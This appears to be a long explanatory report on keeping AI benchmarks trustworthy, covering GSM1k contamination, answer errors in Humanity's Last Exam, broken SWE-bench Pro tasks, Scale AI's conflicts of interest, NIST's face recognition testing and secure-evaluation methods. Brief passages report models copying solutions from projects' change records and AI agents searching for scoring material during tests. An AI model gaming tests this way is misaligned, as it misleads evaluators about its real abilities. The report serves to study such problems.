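Privileged access can't explain much of Astra's score. Astra missed only one problem, so it missed at most one of the problems Epoch AI had withheld. Claude Fable 5 scored within four problems of Astra, although Anthropic had no access to the solutions. A leak from earlier tests remains possible, because the withheld problems had already passed through several companies' servers. But leaks could explain these results only if both OpenAI and Anthropic had benefited from them.

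The four-problem lead is also too small to show that Astra is better than Claude Fable 5. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable did plus four more, the difference could still be chance. When two equally good models differ on four problems, one of them will have solved all four one time in eight.

Sina reported on 12 September 2026 that Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 saturated, 14 months after the tier's launch. Astra had just solved the last problem that no model had solved, so every problem now had at least one correct solution from an AI system, although Astra itself had not scored 100%. Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

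By then Epoch AI had introduced a test that doesn't depend on secret answers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. No company can obtain the answers in advance because nobody knows them, though a mistake in translating a problem into Lean could make a result misleading. Astra solved two of the 68.

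## Humanity's Last Exam, GSM1k and SWE-bench Pro: hidden questions held by Scale AI and its partners

An organization that has public and hidden questions of the same kind can compare a model's scores on the two, as ARC Prize does to look for leaks. Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, helped build three tests that allow this. It published a full comparison for GSM1k, a set of school mathematics questions, and found that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on questions they had not seen. It also set aside hidden questions to detect overfitting on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, but it doesn't appear to have published any scores on them.

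### GSM1k: a new copy of a public mathematics test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By April 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, but the problems and answers were on the web, so memorization could have accounted for part of those scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI paid people to write a matching set. In one of the new problems, Lee has bought six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the price at which he needs to sell them to make $24.

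The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time, all needing about the same number of steps, and wrote a new one that needed as many. They could not use a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out every problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 survived this stage and 1,375 passed a final audit. The team then removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. This left 1,205 questions. The project cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per question.

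Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether the new questions matched GSM8K's. They showed people four GSM8K questions and one new one, and people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K questions and 4.4 new ones. This suggests the new questions were no harder, although a modest difference might not show up in such a small group. The team also tested two models whose training data predated GSM8K, but one of them, GPT-2, got less than 1% right on both sets, so its results are almost no help in comparing them.

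The main results are better evidence of a good match in difficulty. If the new questions had been several points harder, every model should have scored lower on them, but many did not. The table shows the range of drops within each model family, in percentage points, and a minus sign means a model did better on the new questions. Each model saw worked examples before every question. The standard prompt took them from GSM8K's training set, while the alternative prompt used other examples and a different answer format.

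| Family | Models | Drop with standard prompt | Drop with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 | −0.5 to 5.0 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| Mistral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 3 | −1.1 to 2.5 | −1.3 to 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 | −1.7 to −0.8 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 | −2.4 to 0.6 |
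| Gemini (Google) | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 | −1.4 to 3.5 |

The standard error of a single drop is about 1.6 points for a model that scores 80%, so many of these figures could be due to chance. The pattern within model families is more convincing. With the standard prompt, nine of the ten Mistral models and all six Phi models did worse on the new questions.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. The instruction-trained Llama 3 8B lost 6.2 points with one prompt and 2.3 with the other. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 3.1 points higher on the new questions. With the alternative prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on the new questions. The marking program took the last number in each response as the answer, so it marked some correct solutions wrong because of their layout. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard used the same questions,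 but people picked out the final answers. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% there, compared with 82.4% in the study, and this 13-point difference in marking is larger than any drop in the table.

### Why strong models showed no drop

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the leading models did well. The models' developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on GSM1k, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

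A simple formula supports them. If a model can honestly solve a share p of the questions and has memorised the answers to a random share m, its score on the public test rises by

m × (1 − p)

Memorising a fifth of the public questions adds 10 points to the score of a model that can already solve half of them, but only 1.6 points if the model can already solve 92%, which is too little to detect with 1,205 new questions. So when a strong model's score doesn't drop on the new questions, that is good evidence that its public score was about right, but weak evidence that it had never seen the public questions.

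To look for memorisation directly, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This number appears in the abstract as r², the square of the correlation, but the reported p-value of 0.03 fits a correlation of 0.36 across about 37 models. If 0.36 is the correlation itself, the measure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks.

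Some models did not fit the pattern. Two versions of Mixtral 8x22B had the highest and lowest values on this measure, yet their drops were almost the same. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained further on mathematics, lost 7.2 points although it did not assign the GSM8K text an especially high probability. Its training included machine-generated data about correct reasoning steps, which Zhang and colleagues suspect carried information about GSM8K solutions. They add that developers may also collect training problems similar to a benchmark, or choose the model version that scores best on it. The first would be look-alike training and the second adaptive overfitting, and comparing two scores can't distinguish either from contamination.

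### What Scale AI revised and released

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' GSM1k study reported drops of up to 13 points on 1,250 questions. The later version reports a maximum drop of 8 points. Readers can easily miss the correction because the summary of the study on Scale AI's website still gives the old figure.

The first version also promised to publish the questions at the end of 2025, or sooner if three open models of different origins reached 95%. Scale AI uploaded them as a public dataset, *gsm1k*, in 2025. It had retired the mathematics leaderboard that January, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6% and the next five models were within two points of it. Because the test was saturated, publishing the questions did little harm, and it let outsiders check them and repeat the study.

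Testing commercial models in April 2024 had already sent the questions to the developers' servers. As a precaution, the team kept back a small number of checked questions that it had never sent to any model. If a later model had done well on the 1,205 questions but badly on the reserved ones, the gap would have revealed a leak, although so few reserved questions could reveal only a large leak.

### Humanity's Last Exam: a private part with no published scores

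*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a much harder test, which Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Academics and other experts from around the world wrote questions on dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. Every question is short-answer or multiple-choice, so a program can mark it.

The organisers first gave each question to leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. According to Scale AI, the models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. This left 13,000 questions for human review. Reviewers with graduate training gave feedback, then organisers and other experts made the final selection. The first public release had 3,000 questions. The organisers then invited the public to report problems, and the public set now has 2,500.

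Anyone can download those questions with their answers. The organisers also kept back a private set, which Scale AI says it uses to "periodically measure overfitting to the public dataset". Neither the company nor the Center for AI Safety appears to have published a model's scores on both sets, so readers don't know whether Scale AI has found any overfitting.

A comparison of public and private scores could be quite precise even if the private set is much smaller. With 500 private questions and a model that solves half of each set, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points, so a 6-point drop would stand out. To limit exposure of the private questions, the organisers could run the comparison just once for each major model and publish only the two scores.

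### The audit of the chemistry and biology answers

Most of the test is public, so outsiders could check it. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and one of its agents, which searches scientific papers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

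One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it may be neither a gas nor noble, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

FutureHouse blamed how the organisers selected questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Screening by AI models made the problem worse. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the other 95. The organisers reject the 76 questions that the models get right. They keep the other 19 sound questions and all five faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly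 is marked wrong. The screening alone raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

The remedy in GSM1k was to have someone else solve every problem, which removed about a third of the drafts. This check is quick for school arithmetic, but a second expert may need hours to solve a specialised research question.

The organisers replied in a revised version of their preprint. They had reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. They also argued that experts often disagree on difficult questions, particularly in medicine, and that other tests of this kind have similar rates.

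This reply explains much of the difference between the two estimates, and disagreement doesn't prove an error. But even 18% is high for a test on which every question is supposed to have one clear answer. If all those answers were wrong, a flawless model would score only about 82% in these subjects. FutureHouse published a smaller set of questions that it had checked, so users can avoid the doubtful public questions, but not those in the private set. The private questions probably have a similar share of faulty answers, unless the organisers checked them more thoroughly.

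### SWE-bench Pro: three sets of programming tasks

SWE-bench Pro tests whether AI agents can carry out long programming jobs. An agent receives a description of a change that developers once made to a real program, along with the program's code as it was before the change. It writes its own version, and a set of automatic tests decides whether the change works. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) divides its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

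| Set | Tasks | Where the code comes from | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | Open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Commercial | 276 | Start-ups' private code | Scores only |
| Held-out | 858 | Other projects, chosen to resemble the public ones | Neither; reserved for measuring overfitting later |

The start-ups own the commercial code, so Scale AI can't legally release those tasks. A model that does worse on them than on the public tasks hasn't necessarily overfitted, because a start-up's code may be harder to work with or less familiar. The held-out set is better suited to measuring overfitting, but its projects also differ from the public ones, and there may be few of them. *SkillsVote* (2026) counts only 11 projects behind the 731 public tasks. If models' success rates vary from project to project with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the held-out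 tasks also come from 11 projects, the gap between the two sets has a standard error of about 4 points from this variation alone.

On the public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The held-out set could help explain such a fast increase. If a model that solves 80% of the public tasks also solved about 80% of the held-out ones, most of the progress would be genuine, but Scale AI doesn't appear to have published such a result.

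### OpenAI's estimate that 30% of the public tasks are broken

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, which had contaminated tasks, with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing all 731 of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks.

An automatic filter first checked the instructions, tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running code and inspecting the projects, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same detailed review, so the audit may have missed faults.

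In many broken tasks, the tests require details that the instructions never mention, so a correct solution fails. In others, the instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour. These faults lower scores, but some tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The AI-assisted review put 4.1% of all tasks in this last group, and the engineers put 9.4% in it.

These figures don't fully explain how a model could score 80.3%, which means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests explain at most about 69 of those. In at least 36 other cases, the model passed even though the tests or instructions were unfair. With the lower estimate of 200 broken tasks, there are at least 26 such cases.

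A "broken" task can still be solved, since a good programmer can often guess what a project's developers would have done. But a model could also pass an unfair test by remembering the original code, which meets every unstated requirement. Some models didn't need to remember it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models copied solutions from projects' records of past changes.

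OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, because its own models compete on this test, but anyone can repeat its work on the public tasks. Outsiders can't do this for the other 1,134 tasks. Scale AI produced them in much the same way, and if 30% of them are also broken, that makes about 257 held-out tasks and 83 commercial ones. The real numbers could be quite different, because faults depend on how each project's developers wrote their tests. Scale AI's general assurance doesn't rule out similar faults in the hidden tasks, because *SWE-Bench Pro* says that people had verified every task and rewritten the descriptions to include all the necessary details, and OpenAI still found faults in the public ones.

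An unknown number of faulty tasks also makes the planned overfitting check hard to interpret. Suppose a model that has memorised no solutions solves 90% of sound tasks and fails all broken ones. If 30% of the public tasks and 20% of the held-out tasks are broken, it scores 63% on the public set and 72% on the held-out set. An otherwise identical model that gained nine points on the public set by memorising solutions would score 72% on both, so the check would miss the memorisation. Scale AI could run an audit like OpenAI's on the hidden sets and publish the number of faults in each without revealing any tasks. FrontierMath's errors, by contrast, came to light only after its funder, which had access to the problems, noticed them.

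### Scale AI's rules for its private leaderboards

Scale AI also ranks models on tests that it keeps private apart from a few samples. It launched these SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab, in May 2024. They covered coding, following instructions, mathematics and languages other than English. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* reports that each set has roughly 1,000 examples. For every subject except mathematics, people compared responses from two models at a time, and Scale AI calculated a ranking from these comparisons.

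*Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) limits repeat testing to guard against exposure and adaptive overfitting. A model qualifies for a leaderboard only the first time its developer has any model tested on a given set of prompts. Scale AI may make an exception for a major launch if it thinks the risk is low, but it then shows the model in grey with a warning.

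If Scale AI applied the rule without exceptions, it would have to write new prompts whenever a company released a new model. It said only that it would refresh the leaderboards several times a year.

The mathematics leaderboard suggests that exceptions were common. Its final table includes versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro from April, May and August 2024, and versions of GPT-4o from May and August. Unless Scale AI replaced the questions without saying so, Google and OpenAI had already received them before it tested the later versions. The later scores may still be accurate, but the first-test rule can't have protected them.

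### Should a seller of training data rank its customers?

Scale AI claims that its private datasets "can't be gamed". But the concern that Bansal and Maini raise about private evaluations extends to companies that also supply training data. Applied to Scale AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Scale AI sells training data to companies whose models it ranks.
2. It benefits when its customers do well, and its data can help them do well on its tests.
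3. One of the ranked companies, Meta, holds a large stake in Scale AI.
4. Outsiders can't check the rankings, because the questions are secret.

Scale AI's sales of training data are well documented. On the day the leaderboards opened, SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) described the company as a supplier to OpenAI. OpenAI's models came first in three of the four rankings, but they also did well on other companies' tests at the time, so the result isn't evidence of favouritism.

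A Scale AI customer could gain an advantage on a hidden test without anyone leaking a question. Suppose it buys 50,000 mathematics problems from Scale AI, and the people who wrote them also wrote the test or followed similar instructions. Its model would be trained on problems that resemble the test, while a rival that bought its data elsewhere would not have this advantage. Neither limiting each developer to one test nor comparing public and hidden scores would detect this look-alike training. Scale AI could reduce the risk by using different people to write tests and training data, and by disclosing which ranked companies buy its data in the subject being tested.

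Scale AI also has reasons to be fair. Its customers compete with one another, so favouring one could drive the others away, and a ranking that nobody trusts has no commercial value. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, supported the leaderboards at their launch because AI companies have an incentive to game public ones. Public tests do have serious problems, but his argument applies equally to private tests held by an organisation that doesn't sell training data.

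Meta's investment weakens the argument that Scale AI has to treat its customers equally. OODA Loop puts the investment at $14.3 billion and reports that Scale AI lost notable customers in the months that followed. With fewer competing customers and a major owner among the companies it ranks, Scale AI has less to lose by favouring one company. The investment can't have influenced the original GSM1k study or the creation of Humanity's Last Exam, because both came earlier. Meta's small Llama 3 models also had some of the larger drops in the GSM1k study. But Scale AI published SWE-bench Pro after the investment, and it still holds that test's hidden tasks.

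Scale AI doesn't appear to have answered the conflict-of-interest charge directly. In 2024 it called itself a trusted third-party evaluator, promised neutrality, published its methods and said it planned to have outside organisations help review its work. A published review by an organisation with full access to the prompts would be the most useful of these measures, because the reviewers could check the rankings without making the questions public. For GSM1k, outsiders can now check Scale AI's results themselves by running the published questions on any of the 2024 models that are still available.

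## NIST's face recognition tests and other ways to make a secret test checkable

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition software on secret photographs. Developers send in their software, so the photographs never leave the agency, and each developer normally has to wait four months between submissions. This limits who sees the photographs and how much developers can learn about them from their scores. But outsiders still have to trust the photographs and NIST's records of who is in them. It would also be hard to persuade the companies behind the leading language models to hand those models over.

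### How NIST runs the test

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face, and calculates how similar two templates are. In NIST's 1:1 evaluation, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In the 1:N evaluation, it searches for a person in a gallery of up to 12 million people. Both were part of the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which NIST later renamed the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

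Developers submit a compiled library, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST first runs the software on a set of validation images and checks that the output matches what the developer got. These images needn't resemble the secret ones, so they are little help for practice. NIST then times the software, runs the full test and publishes a report. The software may not learn from the test photographs or contact a server. If NIST catches it trying to connect, the agency stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

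The four-month rule still applied when NIST last updated *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), in April 2025. Grother and colleagues say the rule is meant to slow down developers who tune their software to the test data, and to save computing time. Baidu got round ImageNet's limit by opening extra accounts, which would be harder here because NIST requires a signed agreement, an email address at the organisation and a "non-trivial web presence".

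Developers also can't test many versions in private and publish only the best, as companies could on Arena. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), the agency publishes all results with the organisation's name. A developer can withdraw without a trace only before NIST receives the software.

### How much could developers gain from repeated scores?

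A research dataset covers more than 1,200 algorithms from over 400 developers in NIST's 1:1 face recognition evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The count may be incomplete, but it is far below the roughly 10,000 scores that ARC's organisers gave out on 100 tasks.

Some developers have still received many scores. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports that Paravision was on its 23rd submission by late 2026. At one every four months, 23 submissions take more than seven years.

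NIST measures accuracy with two error rates. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the software wrongly treats as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that it fails to match. A stricter threshold for declaring a match lowers the first rate and raises the second, so NIST fixes the false match rate and compares developers on the false non-match rate. On police mugshots, with one false match allowed per 100,000 comparisons, four developers tied for the lowest false non-match rate in November 2026, at 0.20%. Twelve others were at 0.21%.

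The formula from the Baidu case gives a rough estimate of how much a developer could gain by advertising the best-scoring of 23 equally good algorithms. If the test has a million pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person, and each algorithm fails on 0.2% of the pairs, the best-scoring algorithm would look about 0.009 percentage points better than it really is. The gain would be smaller if the algorithms share mistakes.

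That is almost enough to move a developer from the second group to the first, but it would hardly change anyone's view of the software's accuracy. A developer could gain more by using the scores to decide what to work on. NIST reports results for different image types and groups of people, so a developer learns much more from each submission than it would from a single score.

### New photographs and an entry requirement

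NIST stopped accepting submissions to the 1:N evaluation on 30 October 2026 and planned to reopen it on 30 November with new photographs. The new photographs come from a wider range of cameras, vary more in quality and include pictures of the same person taken further apart in time. Biometric Update reports that NIST had not yet said how many there were.

New entrants must first submit an algorithm to the 1:1 evaluation. The algorithm must have a false non-match rate of 2.5% or less when comparing visa photographs with border photographs, with one false match allowed per million comparisons. About 70% of the algorithms with a published result on this measure would pass. In both evaluations, the software must create a template in under two seconds on one core of a specified processor.

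Existing participants can submit to the new 1:N test without waiting out their four months, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules*. The exemption is reasonable because nobody has received scores on the new photographs.

The change lets NIST look for overfitting. If an algorithm from before October ranks near the top on the old photographs but much lower on the new ones, its developer may have tuned it to the old ones, or it may cope badly with ageing or poor cameras. NIST could distinguish these explanations by also collecting a fresh batch of the old kind of photograph. Under the rules that Grother and colleagues described in 2019, NIST would run each developer's two latest algorithms on any new dataset, so it would not need developers to resubmit old software.

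### What outsiders can't check at NIST

NIST publishes error rates, processing times and memory use, and keeps old reports online, so outsiders can find patterns without seeing a photograph. For example, Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that West Africans were the regional group with the greatest disparity for 97.3% of the algorithms in its analysis.

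Outsiders can't examine the photographs. In March 2020, NIST removed images that should not have been in its mugshot test and corrected the results, which lowered every algorithm's rate of missed identifications. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) lists profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls among the removed images.

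The correction also reversed a finding. NIST had compared galleries containing only a recent photograph of each person with galleries containing every photograph it had of them. Software had appeared to do better with the full set of photographs, but after NIST removed the bad images, the software did better with only the recent ones.

Some labels are still wrong. Grother and colleagues note that a few people appear in the data under more than one identity, so NIST may count a false match when software correctly recognises one of them. These labelling errors matter most at very strict settings, where actual false matches are rare.

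Outsiders also have difficulty investigating an odd result, because they don't have the photographs or the software. In September 2026, Sparktex led the comparison of airport kiosk photographs with border photographs at 0.53%, while the rest of the leading group was between 3.7% and 4%. Biometric Update's article on the October and November results names SenseTime as the leader and doesn't explain the change. Sparktex may have had a much better method, or the result or the article may have contained a mistake.

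A good result also does not prove that the product on sale is equally good, because under NIST's agreement a submission does not have to be commercially available. A buyer could ask the seller for the version that NIST tested, but would still need a way to confirm that the seller had supplied it.

NIST has an advantage over most testers of language models because it can repeat an old measurement. The agreement allows it to rerun submitted software if it discovers errors in a test. A tester who reached a model over the internet may find that the company has since changed or withdrawn it.

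### Why companies don't send in their language models

A face recognition algorithm has to fit on NIST's computers and create a template on a single processor core. The leading language models need many specialised chips, so the tester would have to rent or buy expensive equipment. A model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are also the main thing the company sells access to, and anyone who copied them could run the model without paying.

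NIST promises to protect submissions as confidential business information and not to pass them on. An AI company might want stronger protection, because it could lose much more from a single theft than a face recognition developer would. It also has less reason to accept the risk when it can already advertise scores from tests that don't require its weights.

The tester has the opposite problem. If the company keeps the model, the tester has to send its questions to the company's servers, as ARC Prize and Epoch AI do. A tester can avoid this with models whose weights are published, by running them on its own computers. Contests can avoid it too. The winning ARC programs of 2026 ran on Kaggle without internet access.

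### Secure hardware and cryptography

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) propose testing a model without revealing the model to the tester or the questions to the company. They built a system that does this with secure hardware or cryptography.

The hardware method, known as confidential computing, uses a processor that encrypts the memory of a protected program. In a typical test:

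1. The company and the tester agree on a program that asks the questions and marks the answers, and both inspect its code.
2. The processor loads the program and produces a signed statement of exactly what it is running.
3. Each side checks the statement. The company then sends its model and the tester sends the questions, encrypted so that only the protected program can read them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score.

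Both sides have to trust the chip maker, because its signature is their only evidence that the program is running as agreed. They also have to trust that the machine's owner can't break into the protected memory, although researchers have found flaws in several earlier designs. The agreed program must also be free of mistakes, since a forgotten log file could expose the questions as it could on an ordinary server.

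The cryptographic method, secure multi-party computation, doesn't depend on a special chip. Each side splits its numbers into random-looking parts and shares only some of those parts. Suppose the tester has 7, the company has 5, and they want to add them, with totals returning to 0 after 99.

| | Tester's number | Company's number | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part the tester holds | 61 | 38 | 99 |
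| Part the company holds | 46 | 67 | 13 |
| Both parts together | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Neither side can work out the other's number from the one part it has received. In a real test, they would also keep the intermediate results in parts and combine the parts only for the final score, because a tester who saw the total of 12 could subtract its own 7 to find the other side's number.

Addition is easy this way, but multiplication requires the two sides to exchange extra messages. A model with 10 billion parameters does roughly 10 billion multiplications for every word or piece of a word that it writes. Answering one question after 5,000 words of reasoning therefore takes about 50 trillion multiplications. The simpler protocols also rely on both sides following the instructions, and protecting against a side that cheats takes more work.

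Rajore and colleagues report that the overhead is negligible with secure hardware and "tractable" with cryptography. The hardware method therefore seems more practical for large models, although it requires more trust. ARC Prize, Epoch AI and Scale AI do not appear to have used either method for the tests described above.

Both methods deal with exposure, but the company still learns from its score, so the tester would need to limit submissions, as NIST does. The tester should also receive the model's answers. If the system hides them from everyone, nobody will notice when several good models agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong. Because secrecy does not fix bad questions, Rajore and colleagues discuss separate ways to audit a private test's quality.

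In 2026, some AI agents searched for the scoring material during tests, so testers now have to protect it from the agents as well as their developers.

### Publishing a fingerprint of each question

A hash commitment lets a tester keep its questions secret at first and later prove that it did not alter them. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and even the slightest change to the text produces a completely different fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used function that NIST publishes as a standard, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the fingerprint of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

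Suppose a holder has 300 mathematics questions. It would proceed as follows:

1. For each question, it creates a record with the exact wording, the official answer, the marking rules and a long random number called a salt.
2. It calculates the fingerprint of each record.
3. Before testing any model, it publishes all 300 fingerprints somewhere it can't later edit them, with the date.
4. It tests models and states which of the 300 questions counted towards each score.
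5. When it retires the test, it publishes the records. Anyone can calculate the fingerprints again and compare them with the original list.

The salt prevents people from using a fingerprint to find the answer. A company whose server has received the question may know everything in the record except the answer. Without the salt, if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the company could try all 1,000 possibilities and see which gives the published fingerprint. With a random 256-bit salt, it would also have to guess the salt from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, which no computer could do.

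A dishonest holder who wanted to swap one answer for another would need two different records with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, even if the holder prepared both records in advance.

| What might go wrong | Would the fingerprints reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The holder changes an answer after seeing a model's score | Yes, when it publishes the records |
| The holder quietly leaves out some questions | Yes, if it has to list the questions behind each score |
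| An official answer was wrong from the start | No, although readers can check it after publication |
| The holder marked a correct response as wrong | Only if it also publishes the responses |
| A company saw the questions before the test | No |

The holder can still correct mistakes by adding the new record's fingerprint, keeping the old fingerprint and giving the date of the change. After a large correction such as FrontierMath's, readers could eventually see which questions had changed and whether the changes were justified.

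Fingerprints can also make a partial audit convincing while the test is still in use. An outsider picks 20 of the 300 questions at random, and the holder publishes those records. The holder can't swap in better questions because the fingerprints would no longer match. If 10% of the 300 were faulty, the sample would have about an 88% chance of containing at least one faulty question. If 42% were faulty, as in FrontierMath, it would contain about eight on average.

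The holder loses 20 questions this way, but the audit takes little work compared with writing and running the test, though experts would still have to solve the published questions to find the mistakes. A holder that can't spare any questions could instead show the sample to outside reviewers in confidence, much as ARC Prize has a panel of academics oversee its testing. The reviewers could check the fingerprints for the public.

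### Publishing everything except the live questions

The method and sample sentences of M-GATE, the grammar and translation test, are public, so outsiders can check some of its conclusions without seeing the live questions.

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models in 82 configurations and found that they were bad at telling whether a difficult sentence is grammatical. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, the best model scored only 0.36. Models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences.

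With ten to twenty published sentences in each language, an outsider has 300 to 600 in total. A guessing model's score on that many sentences has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.06. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that scores 0.36 from one at chance, but not to rank models with similar scores. Ten to twenty sentences are also too few to show much about a model's performance in any one language.

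The published sentences also have to be typical of the test. Linguists wrote the items for M-GATE, and the developers selected the ones on which current models did worst. If the published sentences come from the rejected items, models will score higher on them than on the test. Burkert and colleagues could settle this by publishing how the models in their study scored on these sentences. New models may train on the sentences, so the comparison works best with models that were released before the sentences were published.

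If another team used the published method and different linguists to write a new test, and got similar results, that would be better evidence than rerunning the same hidden sentences, which would repeat any mistakes in them. But the new test would cost nearly as much as the original. Also, if the team selects sentences that the models of 2027 get wrong, its test will be harder, so its scores won't be comparable with the earlier ones.

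### Using each set once

A holder can also publish all its questions soon after using them, as long as it can produce new ones. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ArxivRoll, which does this every six months. Its questions come from papers recently posted on arXiv.

A program turns a passage from a paper into a multiple-choice question. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences that fill the gaps, or pick the passage that comes next. After testing the models, the developers release the questions and mark the set as expired. Anyone can then inspect the questions and repeat the test on a model that is still available.

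A program generates the questions, so they are easy to replace. Liang and colleagues checwhether the program's random choices affected the results by generating 32 versions of a test from the same computer science papers. A small Llama 3 model's scores had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across the versions, so the random choices had little effect on that model's results. But each real round uses different papers, which could change scores more than a new selection from the same papers would.

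The questions are also only partly secret, because they come from public papers. A model with web search could find the original passage. A model released a few months later may have the papers in its training data, even if its developer never saw the test. ArxivRoll therefore needs papers newer than the model's training data and no web access during the test.

Liang and colleagues use the new questions to estimate how much a model's scores on public tests exaggerate its ability. For one public and one private test on the same subject, their measure is

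2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 50% on the private one gets 0.46. They interpret a high value as a sign that the public score is unreliable. However, the public test might ask models to solve mathematics problems while the private one asks them to put the sentences of a mathematics paper in order. A model that had never seen either test could get the same scores if it found the second task harder. GSM1k gives a more convincing comparison because its writers matched the style and difficulty of the public questions.

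Liang and colleagues compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's and found rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.76 for the three types of question. This moderate match is some evidence that the tasks measure more than skill at arranging sentences, though Arena has its own weaknesses.

### The K Prize: questions from after the deadline

The K Prize goes further by collecting its questions only after entries close. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, set up the contest on Kaggle. Entrants submitted programs that fix software bugs, much as in SWE-bench. The first round closed in March 2025, and the organisers gathered problems that people reported on GitHub after that date, so nobody could have trained a program on them or leaked them in advance.

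The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000. The best systems on SWE-bench Verified were scoring about 75% at the time. Contamination may explain part of that gap, but entrants also had limited computing power and could not call commercial models over the internet, and the new problems may have been harder. Konwinski promised $1 million for the first open model to score above 90%.

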